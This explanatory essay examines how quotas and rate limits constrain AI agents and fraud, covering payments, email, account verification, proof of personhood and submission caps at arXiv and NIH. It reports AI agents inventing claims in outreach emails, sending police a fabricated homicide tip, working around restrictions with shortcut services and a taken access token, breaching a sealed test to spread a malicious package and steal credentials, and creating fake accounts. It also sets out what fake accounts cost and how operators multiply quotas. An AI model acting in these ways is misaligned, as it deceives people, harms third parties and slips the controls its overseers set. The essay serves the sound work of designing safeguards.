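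Mastercard introduced similar tokens for registered agents in 2025. Stripe, which processes payments for online businesses, launched a token that works with one seller, up to a maximum amount and until a set time, and enforces those limits itself. Google's Agent Payments Protocol uses digitally signed instructions from the customer, which can include a price limit and an expiry date. The protocol is a shared standard, so its protection depends on merchants and payment firms checking the purchase against the instructions.

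These limits can be far tighter than a velocity check, but their effect depends on what the amount covers. If a $100 limit applies to each purchase and the agent can reuse the token, 20 purchases could cost $2,000. If the limit applies to the total, the agent can spend at most $100, no matter how long the owner takes to notice a problem. The $500-an-hour rule in the first example would allow $360,000 in a 30-day month.

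A limit on the amount doesn't stop an agent from buying the wrong thing. In *Agentic payments and the new fraud landscape for retailers*, the law firm Hogan Lovells describes an agent that tries to buy a particular brand but buys a look-alike from a fake seller, because someone has manipulated the listings or reviews it reads. The token is genuine and the price is within the limit, so the payment goes through. Visa describes fake shops that take an agent's payment and then reuse the stored card details elsewhere. A token tied to one agent should prevent the reuse, but the owner still loses the first payment.

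Restricting the token to a named merchant would also stop the payment to the fake shop. But the agent could then no longer look for the best price among shops its owner has never heard of, which may be why the owner uses an agent at all. The owner could instead let the agent search freely and issue the token only after approving its choice. That adds a human check to every purchase, so it is more practical for a $900 laptop than for a weekly grocery order.

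Payment firms have their own reasons to keep these credentials narrow. Hogan Lovells points out that customers are generally entitled to a refund for payments they didn't authorise, and a customer may claim that the agent bought something without being asked. The payment firm may then have to refund the purchase even if the goods arrived. A record of the customer's conditions would help settle the dispute if the agent had exceeded them, but not if it had stayed within the limit and bought something useless.

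### When honest agents look like thieves

An agent asked to buy party supplies might order from 12 shops in two minutes. A bank that limits customers to five payments an hour would decline the last seven, even though the customer wanted all of them. The agent might then retry with the customer's other cards, which would look even more like fraud.

FICO's *How Fraud Defences Must Evolve to Protect Agentic Commerce* argues that speed used to suggest fraud because no person could make hundreds of payments in seconds, but an authorised agent can, which "kills velocity as a signal." FICO sells fraud-detection software and presents its own products as part of the answer. The paper makes it plausible that banks decline legitimate agent purchases, but it gives no figures for how often this happens.

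Suppose 1,000 cards a day break a bank's count rule, 900 of them used by thieves and 100 by honest customers in a hurry. If the bank blocks them all, 10% of the blocks are mistakes. If AI agents acting for honest customers then cause another 2,000 cards a day to break the rule, 2,100 of the 3,000 blocks are mistakes, or 70%. The bank still blocks the same 900 cards used by thieves, but many more customers will complain.

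FICO's argument applies to velocity as evidence of fraud, but not to velocity checks as a way to limit losses. A cap of $500 an hour limits the damage from a fast agent whether or not its speed is suspicious. A bank could therefore allow an agent many more payments while keeping the limit on their total value. In the party example, a limit of 50 payments and $500 an hour would allow all 12 orders if they cost $30 each.

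The choice of key can also cause false declines. A shopping service's agents might all connect from one internet address. If agents for 40 different customers each try to buy one item from a shop within a minute, a limit of ten purchases per address would block 30 of the purchases. A limit per customer or per token would allow all 40.

According to Lobo, Visa is giving agent purchases their own identifiers so that banks can apply different risk rules to them. This would help with agents that use Visa's system, but others may shop through an ordinary browser with a saved card. Hogan Lovells warns that attackers will imitate whatever a detection system accepts as human. If known agents got a looser limit than people, thieves would have a reason to imitate agents instead. Hogan Lovells recommends applying several limits at once, including limits per account, device, credential, payment instrument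 and agent provider, so that a thief who gets around one still faces the others.

Under the new EU text, an unusual payment order wouldn't be enough by itself to suspect fraud, though it might justify a closer look. This would also discourage banks from treating speed alone as proof of fraud. A bank that refuses a payment would have to tell the payer why and how to challenge the decision. An agent's owner may first learn from this notice that something has gone wrong, unless it goes to an inbox that only the agent reads.

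## Harm from agents that stay within the quotas

In the autumn of 2025, four Claude agents at AI Village tried to send about 300 emails to strangers in two weeks. Together they averaged about 21 a day, or 1% of the 2,000 that Google allows from a single Workspace account. According to Tekofsky's *What did we learn from the AI Village in 2025?*, each agent has its own Google account, so each account averaged only about five a day. Even a cap of 20 a day, like the one on Nylas's free plan, would rarely have affected them.

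### How the emails went wrong

The agents' goal in late October was to reduce global poverty. Claude Opus 4.1 built a web tool that checks which benefits a person may be eligible for, and the others helped promote it. According to AI Digest's timeline, the agents switched to emailing more than 50 charities after their Reddit campaign was blocked.

Heifer International, the only charity to answer, replied to two of the agents and turned both down. According to AI Village, Claude Sonnet 4.5 then told the other agents that Heifer had declined but had also "validated" the tool. The claim became more exaggerated over dozens of emails. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote that Heifer had fully adopted the tool. Opus 4.1 had recorded the rejection correctly in its notes, but told other charities that Heifer was deploying the tool globally.

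In November, the agents promoted a puzzle game to journalists and podcast hosts. Most of the agents wrote accurate emails at first but started inventing facts after five or ten emails. Haiku claimed that major healthcare organisations were using the game, and Claude Sonnet 3.7 made up testimonials from teachers. A limit of five emails per task might have ended the campaign while most of the claims were still true, but it would have made the agents useless for most outreach.

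Other models had the same email quota. GPT-5 sent seven emails with similar invented claims, while Gemini 2.5 Pro sent seven truthful ones, so the difference in harm can't be due to the quota.

Most of the addresses didn't exist, so only a few dozen emails reached anyone. These took up a little of their readers' time, but some misrepresented Heifer to other charities. The earlier formula for maximum harm counts only the people an action reaches, so it leaves out damage to someone the message is about unless *h* is large enough to include it.

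Tekofsky warns against generalising from AI Village, which runs one copy of each model and has no control group. The case shows that an agent can do this, but not how often agents do.

### The thank-you notes

On Christmas Day 2025, the agents' goal was to do random acts of kindness. Claude Opus 4.5 decided to thank famous programmers. It emailed Anders Hejlsberg at 10:14, Guido van Rossum at 10:28 and Rob Pike, a co-creator of the Go programming language, at 10:43. Pike responded with a furious public post.

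In *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop "act of kindness"* (2025), the programmer Simon Willison reconstructed the episode from AI Village's logs. He shows that the agent found Pike's real address in the public record of a change Pike had made to Go's code. The agents promoting the poverty tool had mostly guessed at addresses. An agent that looks up addresses can reach perhaps ten times as many people with the same number of messages counted by Google.

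The agent's Sent folder then held 59 messages, or 3% of one day's allowance. It worked by clicking through Gmail's web page, which took about 15 minutes per email. The Village ran for four to five hours a day at the time, so the agent could send at most 20 emails a day. Its slowness therefore held it to about a hundredth of what Google allowed. That protection won't last, because an agent using Gmail's API can send a message in seconds. The Village has also grown to 27 agents running eight hours a day, according to Asterisk's *What To Expect When You're Expecting (A World of Multi-Agent Systems)*.

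On 26 December, the operators told the agents to stop sending unsolicited email. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, thought the emails had wasted very little time, but conceded that the operators should probably have made the change during the poverty campaign. AI Village had published its account of the 300 emails on 21 November, so the operators had known about the problem for at least 35 days. A single Workspace account could have sent 70,000 messages in that time within its quota. Detection time therefore includes the time people take to decide that a known problem is serious enough to stop.

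Willison argues that the real problem was letting agents write to strangers without human review, and objects that AI Village had focused on the errors in the emails instead. Requiring review would have prevented the Christmas emails, which contained no obvious falsehoods. Willison also notes that blocking the agents' Workspace accounts wouldn't have been enough, since an agent with a web browser can register for free email elsewhere.

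### A false tip to the police

On 18 July 2026, Claude Haiku 4.5 sent the Philadelphia police a made-up tip about an unsolved homicide. Anthropic was running an automated test in which the model invented example tasks for randomly selected web pages and then carried them out, and one of those pages had a police tip form.

Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) reports that the model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit filling in forms. The model wrote that it recalled seeing someone "matching the description" near the street named on the page, although the page contained no description. It left the name and contact fields empty.

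The police later found the tip in the website's records, marked as spam, and confirmed that it had never reached them, according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026). If investigators had believed it, they could have wasted days or suspected an innocent person. A quota could not have prevented the submission, because even a limit of one tip per visitor would have allowed it.

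Anthropic discovered the tip on 28 September, 72 days after the model sent it. The company told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the incident "unacceptable". They hadn't noticed the tip themselves, and because it came through an anonymous form, they wouldn't have known whom to complain to.

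The tip was one of several incidents in Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026). In others, Claude exploited a software flaw to run commands on a server, and used link-shortening services to get around limits in its own tool for fetching web pages. Some of the websites belonged to US government agencies. In one case, Claude took an access token from a state agency's public dashboard and queried the agency's database without paying the usual fee, so the fee did not limit how much it used the database.

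Anthropic says these cases had "minimal real-world impact". It attributes most of them to what it calls persistence, in which Claude works around a restriction when it can't complete a task as given. An agent with this tendency may look for another account or platform after it reaches a quota.

### What a quota permits in 72 days

The table shows how much an agent could do under some of the quotas described earlier if nobody stopped it for 72 days, starting on 18 July.

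| Quota | Allowance | Most in 72 days |
|---|---|---|
| Exchange Online recipients | 10,000 a day | 720,000 |
| Google Workspace messages | 2,000 a day | 144,000 |
| X direct messages, unverified account | 500 a day | 36,000 |
| WhatsApp new chats | 150 a month | 450 |
| Pix night-time transfers | R$1,000 a night | R$72,000 |
| Google campaign with a $50 daily budget | $1,520 a month | $4,440 |

When detection is slow, quotas with long windows limit harm best. If WhatsApp allowed 150 new chats a day instead of 150 a month, an agent could start 10,800 in 72 days.

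An agent that used these quotas in full would probably be noticed within 72 days. Some of its 144,000 unwanted emails would lead to complaints, and Google might restrict the account. The false tip went undetected partly because there was only one. Agents that use very little of their quota are therefore likely to go undetected the longest, so a well-meaning operator's agent is unlikely to reach the totals in the table. A fraudster, however, can choose a pace that draws little attention.

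### Better messages under the same quota

Researchers at the University of Zurich tested how well AI-written comments could change people's minds on Reddit. They used r/ChangeMyView, a community of almost four million users where people post an opinion and invite others to challenge it. A poster who finds a reply convincing awards its author a "delta".

The experiment ran from November 2024 to March 2025. The Decoder's *Researchers used AI to manipulate Reddit users, scrapped study after backlash* reports that the AI accounts posted 1,783 comments, which is about 15 a day. Each of the 34 accounts therefore commented less than once every two days on average. An unverified account on X can post 200 replies a day.

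*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' preliminary write-up, reports that the system randomly assigned each post to one of three conditions. In the first, the models saw only the post. In the second, they also received the poster's likely gender, age, ethnicity, location and politics, which another model had inferred from the poster's last 100 posts and comments. The third used a model trained on comments that had earned deltas. For each post, the system wrote 16 candidate replies and used a language model to pick the best in a knockout tournament. A researcher then checked the winner for harmful content.

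| Author of the comment | Share that earned a delta | Comments needed for 18 deltas, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary users | 2.7% | 667 |
| AI trained on successful comments | 9.0% | 200 |
| AI that saw only the post | 16.8% | 107 |
| AI that also saw a personal profile | 18.0% | 100 |

At these rates, an AI account with a quota of 100 comments could change as many minds as ordinary users do with 667. A platform would have to lower the AI account's quota to 15 comments to keep it from changing more minds than ordinary users do with 100.

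Personal profiles contributed little to the system's advantage. The difference between 16.8% and 18.0% is well within the margin of error, with 95% confidence intervals of 12% to 23% and 13% to 25%. Most of the advantage came from how the system wrote and selected its arguments, so rules against profiling users would not remove it.

The comparison with ordinary users is less certain than the comparison between AI conditions, because only the AI conditions were randomised. Many users write quickly, while the system chose the best of 16 drafts. The researchers also excluded 55% of the posts they had answered because those posts were later deleted, which could bias the rates if unconvinced posters deleted more often. But the personalised comments ranked above 98% of even the experienced users who had earned at least 30 deltas.

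In some comments, the accounts also posed as a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, among others, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025). Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the study "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Fiesler objected that the researchers had deceived people without their consent. The researchers argued that the topic was important enough to justify breaking the community's rules.

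The university's ethics committee had recommended changes, but its advice wasn't binding. Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, and the researchers decided not to publish their results, according to 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing Formal Legal Demands Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*. If deception itself is the harm, every comment from a false persona was harmful, whether or not it earned a delta.

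Reddit's automated spam filters did catch 21 of the 34 accounts before that, according to a 404 Media article that Administrata reposted as *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users*. The filters "shadowbanned" these accounts, hiding their posts from other people without telling the accounts' owners. So a platform can sometimes detect an account that posts very little. The researchers write, however, that nobody in the community raised concerns that AI might have written the comments.

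Targeted phishing poses the same problem for a sending limit. Suppose a generic scam email fools one recipient in 2,000, while one tailored using research into the recipient's job and colleagues fools one in 50. At 2,000 messages a day, the generic email fools one person and the targeted email fools 40. If each victim loses $500, daily losses rise from $500 to $20,000. The provider would have to cut the quota to 50 messages a day to bring losses back to $500.

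The labour of researching targets used to limit this kind of fraud. A person who spends half an hour on each target can write only 16 emails in an eight-hour day. An agent that needs two minutes per target could write 720 in 24 hours, 45 times as many, and would use about a third of the Workspace allowance. Quotas matter more now that research takes so little time, but Google's is too high to limit this fraud as much as human labour did.

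### When one action is enough

In one of Anthropic's cybersecurity tests, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to PyPI, the public library where programmers download Python code. Anthropic had meant to seal the test off from the internet. Fifteen systems downloaded and ran the package, according to Android Authority's *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests* (2026).

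One of these systems belonged to a security company that installs packages to scan them for malware. According to Virtualization Review's *Now Claude AI Goes Rogue* (2026), the code sent the company's credentials to a collection point, and Claude then used them to get into more of the company's systems. PyPI's security systems removed the package automatically. Only an upload limit of zero could have prevented the harm, but a security check before publication might have stopped the first copy.

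A single action can also hurt the agent's owner. In February 2026, twenty researchers spent two weeks testing OpenClaw agents that had their own email accounts. *Agents of Chaos*, by Shapira, Wendler and colleagues, describes how one researcher asked someone else's agent to keep a secret and then to delete the email containing it. The agent had no tool for deleting individual messages. After the researcher approved twice, it reset its whole local email setup and lost access to its mail. A sending quota would not have prevented this, because the agent sent nothing in the process.

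### Runaway loops and the case for quotas

Quotas are much better suited to agents that repeat themselves. Shapira and colleagues told an agent to check its email and respond when appropriate, and it kept answering messages it had already answered. The researchers had given it no rule for when to stop. They first asked the agent to keep track of its replies, and finally told it to answer only unread mail.

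OpenClaw can wake an agent every 30 minutes, or 48 times a day. If the agent answered the same ten old emails each time, it would send 480 replies a day, less than a quarter of what a Workspace account allows. Google's limit would stop it only if it answered at least 42 emails each time. A cap of 20 replies a day would stop it after the second round.

The known bursts were also small compared with current quotas. Chris Boyd's OpenClaw agent sent more than 500 iMessages, so any limit Apple applied was too high or too slow to prevent that. A reader's comment below Schneier's *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns* describes another case, in which the mathematician Hannah Fry had an agent sell novelty mugs. The agent reportedly emailed about 200 recipients after being threatened with shutdown if it made no sale. That is a tenth of a Workspace account's daily allowance.

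At AI Village and in the study by Shapira and colleagues, people stopped the unwanted emails by changing the agents' instructions. The public record probably leaves out many cases in which quotas did stop a runaway agent, because an agent that sends the same message 20 times and then hits a cap is unlikely to make the news.

Other platform controls can stop agents before volume becomes an issue. The security expert Bruce Schneier published an email from a self-described AI agent that had spent 20 hours trying to earn money online. The agent listed obstacles including captchas, distrust of its internet address, a minimum account age and delays before payments cleared. It did not list a sending quota, but it had sent only seven emails, six of which the receiving servers accepted. Schneier acknowledged that a person might have been posing as an agent.

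Quotas are most useful in the time between a complaint and someone acting on it. Suppose each message has a chance *c* of prompting a complaint that reaches the operator, who takes *L* days to stop the agent. On average, the agent sends 1/*c* messages up to and including the first one that prompts a complaint. It can then send up to *q* × *L* more, so the expected total is at most

**1/c + q × L**

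Only the second part depends on the quota. The next table assumes that the operator takes one day to act.

| Type of message | Chance of a complaint | Total with 2,000 a day | Total with 50 a day |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clumsy sales pitch | 1 in 200 | 2,200 | 250 |
| Convincing fraud | 1 in 20,000 | 22,000 | 20,050 |

The lower quota prevents almost nine-tenths of the sales pitch messages, but less than a tenth of the fraud messages if complaints are the only way to detect the problem. The same reasoning applies to bursts of other actions. In another incident that Anthropic disclosed, a research model scanned about 9,000 targets on the internet. A limit of 100 new targets an hour would have stretched that scan over almost four days, long enough for someone to notice and interrupt it.

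The lower quota also makes the fraud take about 400 days instead of 11. The delay matters if the operator checks the agent's work on a schedule instead of waiting for complaints. With weekly reviews, an agent limited to 2,000 messages a day can send at most 14,000 between reviews, while one limited to 50 a day can send at most 350.

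## Many accounts and many users

A quota of 100 messages a day per account lets 1,000 accounts send 100,000 a day, whether they belong to one fraudster or to 1,000 people who each use an AI assistant. The quota doesn't limit the number of accounts, which is *A* in the earlier formula for maximum harm.

The fraudster and the 1,000 people may produce the same total, but they call for different remedies. A platform can remove the fraudster's extra accounts or make them harder to create, but neither remedy applies to the 1,000 people, because each of them has only one account.

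### The Sybil attack

*The Sybil Attack*, Douceur's original account of the problem, is about peer-to-peer networks, which have no central owner. In these networks, strangers' computers store files or do calculations for one another. Giving the same job to several computers protects the network against faulty or hostile ones. This protection fails if one computer poses as all the others, which Douceur called a Sybil attack.

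Douceur separates entities, such as people or machines, from the identities they present. Without a trusted authority to match the two, the only direct way to show that two identities belong to different entities is to set them a task that one entity couldn't do alone. For example, a system could ask every newcomer to solve a puzzle that takes a lot of computing.

Douceur proves that, under such tests, an attacker with *ρ* times the resources of the weakest participant the system must accept can present *ρ* identities. A puzzle that a cheap phone can solve therefore lets someone with the computing power of 1,000 cheap phones pass as 1,000 people. If the system tests newcomers at different times, the number of identities has no limit, because the attacker can reuse the same resources for each test.

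Asking existing members to vouch for new ones doesn't solve the problem either. If a system admits anyone whom three members vouch for, an attacker who controls three identities can add as many more as they like.

Unlike these systems, a social network or email provider has one company issuing all the accounts. But the company usually doesn't know who is behind each account, so it relies on identification by others, such as phone companies or banks. It also checks newcomers one at a time, as they sign up. In practice, the number of accounts an operator can open depends on how much it costs to pass each check.

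The agent, rather than its operator, may open the extra accounts. In July 2026, a model made fake accounts during a test by the UK AI Security Institute.

### What a verified account costs

Most online platforms ask new users to confirm a phone number by entering a code from a text message. SIM farms, which run thousands of SIM cards at once, sell these confirmations to people who want fake accounts. *Mapping the online manipulation economy* (Dek, Kyrychenko and colleagues, Science, 2025) presented the Cambridge Online Trust and Safety Index (COTSI), which tracks the prices of these confirmations daily for 197 countries and more than 500 platforms.

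The researchers found 17 vendors, ranked them by web traffic and concentrated on the top ten. They built the index from vendors that openly list their prices and stock. COTSI's *Methodology* lists five vendors in the index, while the University of Cambridge's *Price of a bot army revealed across hundreds of online platforms* lists four at any one time, with others in reserve. A script collects the listings, and COTSI averages the prices, weighting each by the stock available. The averages therefore reflect asking prices, which may differ from what buyers pay.

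The following averages cover the year to July 2025.

| Country | Average price | Platform | Average price |
|---|---|---|---|
| Japan | $4.93 | WhatsApp | $1.02 |
| Australia | $3.24 | Telegram | $0.89 |
| United States | $0.26 | Amazon | $0.12 |
| United Kingdom | $0.10 | TikTok, LinkedIn | $0.11 |
| Russia | $0.08 | X, Instagram | $0.10 |

Some purchases fail. When the researchers tried to verify fake US Facebook accounts, 21% of attempts succeeded with one large vendor and over 90% with another. If a vendor charges $0.10 for every attempt, a working account costs about $0.48 at the lower success rate and $0.11 at the higher one.

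### What it costs to exceed a quota

An operator who can buy accounts doesn't face a fixed ceiling. The quota instead determines how many accounts the operator needs, and therefore what each action costs:

**verification cost per 1,000 actions = 1,000 × price ÷ (daily quota × days the account survives)**

Suppose verifying an account costs $0.10, each account may take 250 actions a day, and the platform removes the account after one day. Then 1,000 actions cost 1,000 × $0.10 ÷ 250 = $0.40. The figure of 250 matches X's daily limit on posts and replies for a free account.

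| Price of a verification | Cost per 1,000 actions if accounts survive one day | If they survive 30 days |
|---|---|---|
| $0.10 | $0.40 | $0.01 |
| $0.26 | $1.04 | $0.03 |
| $4.93 | $19.72 | $0.66 |

Cutting the quota from 250 to 25 would raise the cost in the first example to $4 per thousand actions, so an operator with $4,000 could buy a million actions instead of ten million. Removing bad accounts after one day instead of 30 raises the cost as much as cutting the quota to a thirtieth, but honest users keep their full allowance.

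Long windows also raise the cost per action of using many accounts. WhatsApp reportedly limits an account to 150 new chats a month, so if an account costs $1.02 and survives for a month, 1,000 new chats cost $6.80. That is about 500 times the cost of 1,000 actions on a platform where verification costs $0.10, the limit is 250 actions a day and accounts also survive for a month.

Whether any of these costs deters an operator depends on how much the actions earn. In the earlier phishing example, a generic scam fooled one recipient in 2,000 and took $500 from each victim, so it earned $250 per 1,000 messages. A cost of $0.40 hardly matters by comparison. If each account could take 250 actions and survived one day, a verification would have to cost $62.50 before the scam stopped being profitable.

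Fake engagement earns less, but it still earns far more than the verification costs. COTSI cites a study in which €10 bought either 200 comments (€50 per 1,000) or 10,000 likes (€1 per 1,000). A seller of likes can therefore absorb a much smaller rise in account prices than a seller of comments. A rise from $0.10 to $0.50 might put the seller of likes out of business without deterring anyone who runs a profitable fraud.

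The $0.40 leaves out several costs:

- failed verifications
- the computing needed to write the messages
- internet connections and the operator's own work
- waiting, where a platform gives new accounts a lower quota
- the risk of prosecution

Computing alone could cost more than verification. If an AI model uses a tenth of a cent of computing to write each message, 1,000 messages cost $1. An agent that researches every recipient would cost more.

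The formula also assumes that the price of an account stays the same however many the operator buys, but demand may raise it. The Cambridge researchers looked at eight platforms in the 30 days before each of 61 national elections and found that account prices rose by an average of 12% for Telegram and 15% for WhatsApp. They think people running influence campaigns were buying more accounts. If so, the rise was too small to discourage them much, since a 15% increase raises the WhatsApp cost only from $6.80 to $7.82 per 1,000 new chats.

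### Making accounts harder to obtain

The University of Cambridge attributes the high prices in Japan and Australia to expensive SIM cards and rules that require photo identification. Japan's average price is 49 times the UK's, but comparing countries can't separate the effect of the identity rules from that of SIM card prices.

Jon Roozenbeek, one of the study's leaders, calls the need for a phone number and SIM hardware a "choke point". But a vendor can spread the cost of a card over many sales, because one card can verify accounts on hundreds of platforms. If a vendor sells 100 verifications per card, a rule that adds $10 to a card's cost adds only $0.10 to each verification. That would double the UK average and raise the cost in the first example from $0.40 to $0.80. Limiting how many cards one person may register would probably do more than making each card slightly more expensive, because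 it restricts how many cards a vendor can get.

National rules protect some platforms much better than others. WhatsApp and Telegram accounts are tied to phone numbers that other users can see, so someone who wants to pass as Japanese needs a Japanese number. On Facebook, an account registered in Russia can post about an American election without most readers noticing where it was registered. This may be why the researchers found no link between elections and prices on Facebook or Instagram. For these platforms, the cheapest country largely determines the price, and strict rules in Japan do little to protect Japanese users.

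A Russian law banned people from registering accounts for others, and vendors suspended verifications with Russian numbers from September 2025. Vendors based in Russia kept selling numbers from other countries. At the average prices in the index, a buyer who didn't care about the country could have switched from a Russian number to a British one for two cents more.

In April 2025, the UK became the first European country to pass a law against SIM farms. Such laws give police grounds to seize the equipment, and each card they seize could have been used for many accounts. The effect on prices will last only until vendors replace the cards, and many vendors work from places with little legal oversight. COTSI could help measure the effect of raids. A successful raid should reduce the stock on sale and raise prices, and the time stock and prices take to recover would indicate how much the police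 had achieved.

Platforms can act without the police by linking accounts that share a device or payment method and giving them one allowance between them, much as Meta does with all of a business's WhatsApp numbers. Suppose a platform pools the quotas of all accounts on the same phone, and a used phone costs $50. An operator who wants 1,000 separate allowances must then spend $50,000 on phones, plus $100 on verifications at $0.10 each. The operator can reuse the phones for new accounts unless the platform bans them, so the extra cost per action depends on whether the platform also bans the phone when it removes an account.

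Linking accounts can also hurt innocent users. A family may share a tablet, library visitors share computers, and a company may pay for 40 employees' accounts with one card. If the platform pools their quotas, one person's agent can use up everyone's allowance, and if it bans a shared device, everyone who uses it loses access. The platform also has to collect information about honest users' devices and payments to find the links.

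### Proof of personhood

A more ambitious proposal is to give each person only one credential proving that they are a real person, so that platforms can count actions per credential instead of per account. Some versions rely on government identity documents, others on a scan of the face or iris. Douceur noted that earlier methods of establishing people's identities online generally depended on some direct contact in the physical world, and these proposals also need it.

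If the system worked perfectly, one person could use only one allowance. With a limit of 250 actions a day, an operator who wanted a million actions a day would need the credentials of 4,000 people. Some people might lend or sell theirs, so *A* would still have a price, but it would depend on what people charge for their credentials instead of what a text message costs.

The credential would show that a person exists, but its owner could still let an agent use the account all day. Personhood checks therefore limit how many allowances one operator can collect, but they don't prevent agents from using those allowances.

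The main objection is the loss of privacy. If every platform received the same identifier, companies could combine a person's dating profile, political posts and shopping into one record. Cryptography can reduce this danger by giving each platform a different identifier that other platforms can't link to their own. The body that issues the credentials may still know who has one, and a government could demand its records. Iris scans raise a further problem because people can't change their irises after a leak, as they could a password.

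Even a well-designed system would disadvantage people who have good reasons for a second account. A teacher may want to keep political comments separate from a professional profile, and someone hiding from a violent former partner may need an account that nobody connects with the old one. The platform could let each person open several accounts that share one quota, but it would have to know which accounts belong to the same person. People who lack documents or are unwilling to give a scan would need another way to sign up, and it would have to be strict enough not to become the easiest route for fraudsters.

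These burdens are easier to justify where a fake account can do serious damage. Requiring proof of personhood to send 2,000 messages a day to strangers restricts far fewer people than requiring it to read a forum or post once a week.

### When everybody obeys the limit

Researchers post papers on arXiv, a free online archive, usually before peer review. Volunteer moderators check each submission. On 1 October 2026, arXiv began limiting every submitter to two papers per calendar month and three active submissions at a time.

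Boboris (2026) explains in *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* that the time needed to write a paper used to put a practical limit on how many an author could submit, and arXiv's moderators would restrict anyone well above it. AI has made that limit much less clear. Submissions to arXiv rose from 9,869 in September 2016 to 20,569 in September 2024 and 40,363 in September 2026. The September 2026 submissions led to almost 9,000 support requests, more than one for every five papers. Boboris calls the new limit a "stopgap" while arXiv works out what to expect of authors who use AI.

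In October, submissions rose again, to a record 42,152, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

A rise is quite possible even if every submitter obeys. If *c* is the cap and *xᵢ* is the number of papers that person *i* would otherwise submit, then

**most papers the cap can remove = sum of max(*xᵢ* − *c*, 0) over all submitters**

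The cap can remove only the papers above it, so someone who would have submitted five contributes three to this sum, and anyone who would have submitted one or two contributes nothing.

Suppose 33,800 people would submit 40,000 papers between them in a month:

| Papers each person would submit | People | Papers without a cap | Papers with a cap of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30,000 | 30,000 | 30,000 |
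| 2 | 3,000 | 6,000 | 6,000 |
| 5 | 800 | 4,000 | 1,600 |
| **Total** | **33,800** | **40,000** | **37,600** |

The cap removes 2,400 papers, or 6% of the total. If 8% of the people who would have submitted one paper use AI to write a second, those papers would replace all 2,400. If everyone submitted two, the total would be 67,600 without anyone breaking the rule.

The real reduction may be smaller than the sum. A person with three papers ready in October can submit the third in November, so the cap only delays that paper. The cap also applies only to the person who submits a paper, and the academic blogger telescoper (2026) expects large collaborations to divide their submissions among co-authors.

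### What the October figures can't prove

To judge the cap's effect, one has to know how many papers would have arrived without it. The September figure doesn't provide that, so the record in October isn't enough to conclude that the cap failed.

arXiv received 1,789 more papers in October than in September, an increase of 4.4%. But October is a day longer, and submissions per day rose by only about 1%, from 1,345 to 1,360. Between September 2024 and September 2026, submissions grew by an average of 2.8% a month. Whether the cap seems to have reduced submissions depends on whether that growth is applied to September's daily rate or its monthly total. The daily rate gives about 42,900 submissions for October, roughly 750 more than arXiv received. The monthly total gives about 41,500, which is fewer than arXiv received.

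Neither estimate allows for seasonal patterns, such as academics returning from summer holidays or preparing for conference deadlines. Growth may also have sped up during 2026 as AI models improved. An effect of a few per cent would be hard to detect with one month of data.

Other changes at arXiv make the comparison even harder. According to Gault (2026), arXiv stopped accepting review articles and position papers in computer science a little less than a year before the cap. In January 2026, it began requiring new authors to get an endorsement from an existing author. Previously, an academic email address had been enough. In May, it announced one-year bans for researchers who submit careless AI-written work. If submissions fall in 2027, any of these measures might be responsible.

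A better test would follow people who used to submit more than two papers a month and compare them with people who submitted one or two. If the cap works, submissions from the first group should fall sharply relative to those from the second. Researchers would also need to check whether the first group's co-authors began to submit more, because papers submitted by a co-author instead would otherwise be counted as prevented by the cap.

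The total number of submissions may also be the wrong measure of success. Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's editorial advisory council, told Gault that a fairly small share of authors submit many low-quality papers and take up too much of the moderators' time. Other authors' papers can wait days or weeks as a result. If the cap makes heavy submitters choose their best two papers, moderators may have an easier job even with more papers overall. Waiting times and rejection rates would show this better.

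The cap may also discourage authors from splitting one study into several thin papers, which arXiv lists among its problems. An author who can submit only two papers has a reason to put more into each. Most of the quotas in earlier sections lack this benefit; a limit on emails, for example, doesn't usually lead senders to write better ones.

### Grant applications and self-published books

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funds medical research, sets a much stricter limit of six applications a year for each principal investigator, the researcher who leads a project. The rule took effect with applications due on 25 September 2025. NIH (2025) reports evidence that AI tools had enabled investigators to submit more than 40 applications in a single round. An investigator who would have submitted 40 in one round now has to drop at least 34 of them, or 85%.

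NIH expected the limit to affect relatively few people. Suppose that out of 1,000 investigators, ten would each have submitted ten applications. The cap removes 40 of their 100 applications. If 40 of the other 990 investigators each submit one more, the total is the same as it was before the cap.

NIH also refuses to treat applications that AI has substantially written as the applicant's own ideas, but enforcing that rule requires detecting AI-written text. The cap works without detection, so it restrains someone who submits 40 AI-written applications, but also someone who wrote seven good ones by hand.

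NIH and arXiv count shared work differently. According to Wake Forest CTSI's *Research Administration Network Update* (2026), an NIH application counts towards the limit of each investigator it names as a leader, alone or jointly. Five researchers who lead every project together can therefore submit only six applications a year between them. On arXiv, each paper counts against only one of its authors, so five people who write every paper together can submit ten a month, or 120 a year.

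Counting every leader makes it harder to multiply the allowance, but it gives researchers a reason to leave colleagues' names off. When NIH asked for comments on a different cap, on the number of grants an investigator may hold at once, some respondents raised this problem, warning that investigators could give up the formal role of leader while keeping control of the work (NIH, 2026). Others worried that researchers would avoid joining shared projects, or would ask for more money in fewer, larger applications. A cap on the number of grants doesn't limit their size, just as a cap on the number of payments doesn't limit their total value.

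Amazon's limit on self-published books is far looser. In 2023, the company lowered its limit on new titles to three a day for each user of Kindle Direct Publishing, its self-publishing service. It hadn't seen a sudden rise in new books but wanted to guard against abuse, according to Publishers Weekly's *KDP will limit daily number of new titles*. Amazon expected the change to affect very few publishers and let them ask for exceptions. It confirmed the limit to the Authors Guild, a writers' organisation, and said the number might change.

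| Cap | Most per person in a year | Most from 1,000 people in a year |
|---|---|---|
| NIH, six applications a year | 6 | 6,000 |
| arXiv, two papers a month | 24 | 24,000 |
| Amazon, three new titles a day | 1,095 | 1,095,000 |

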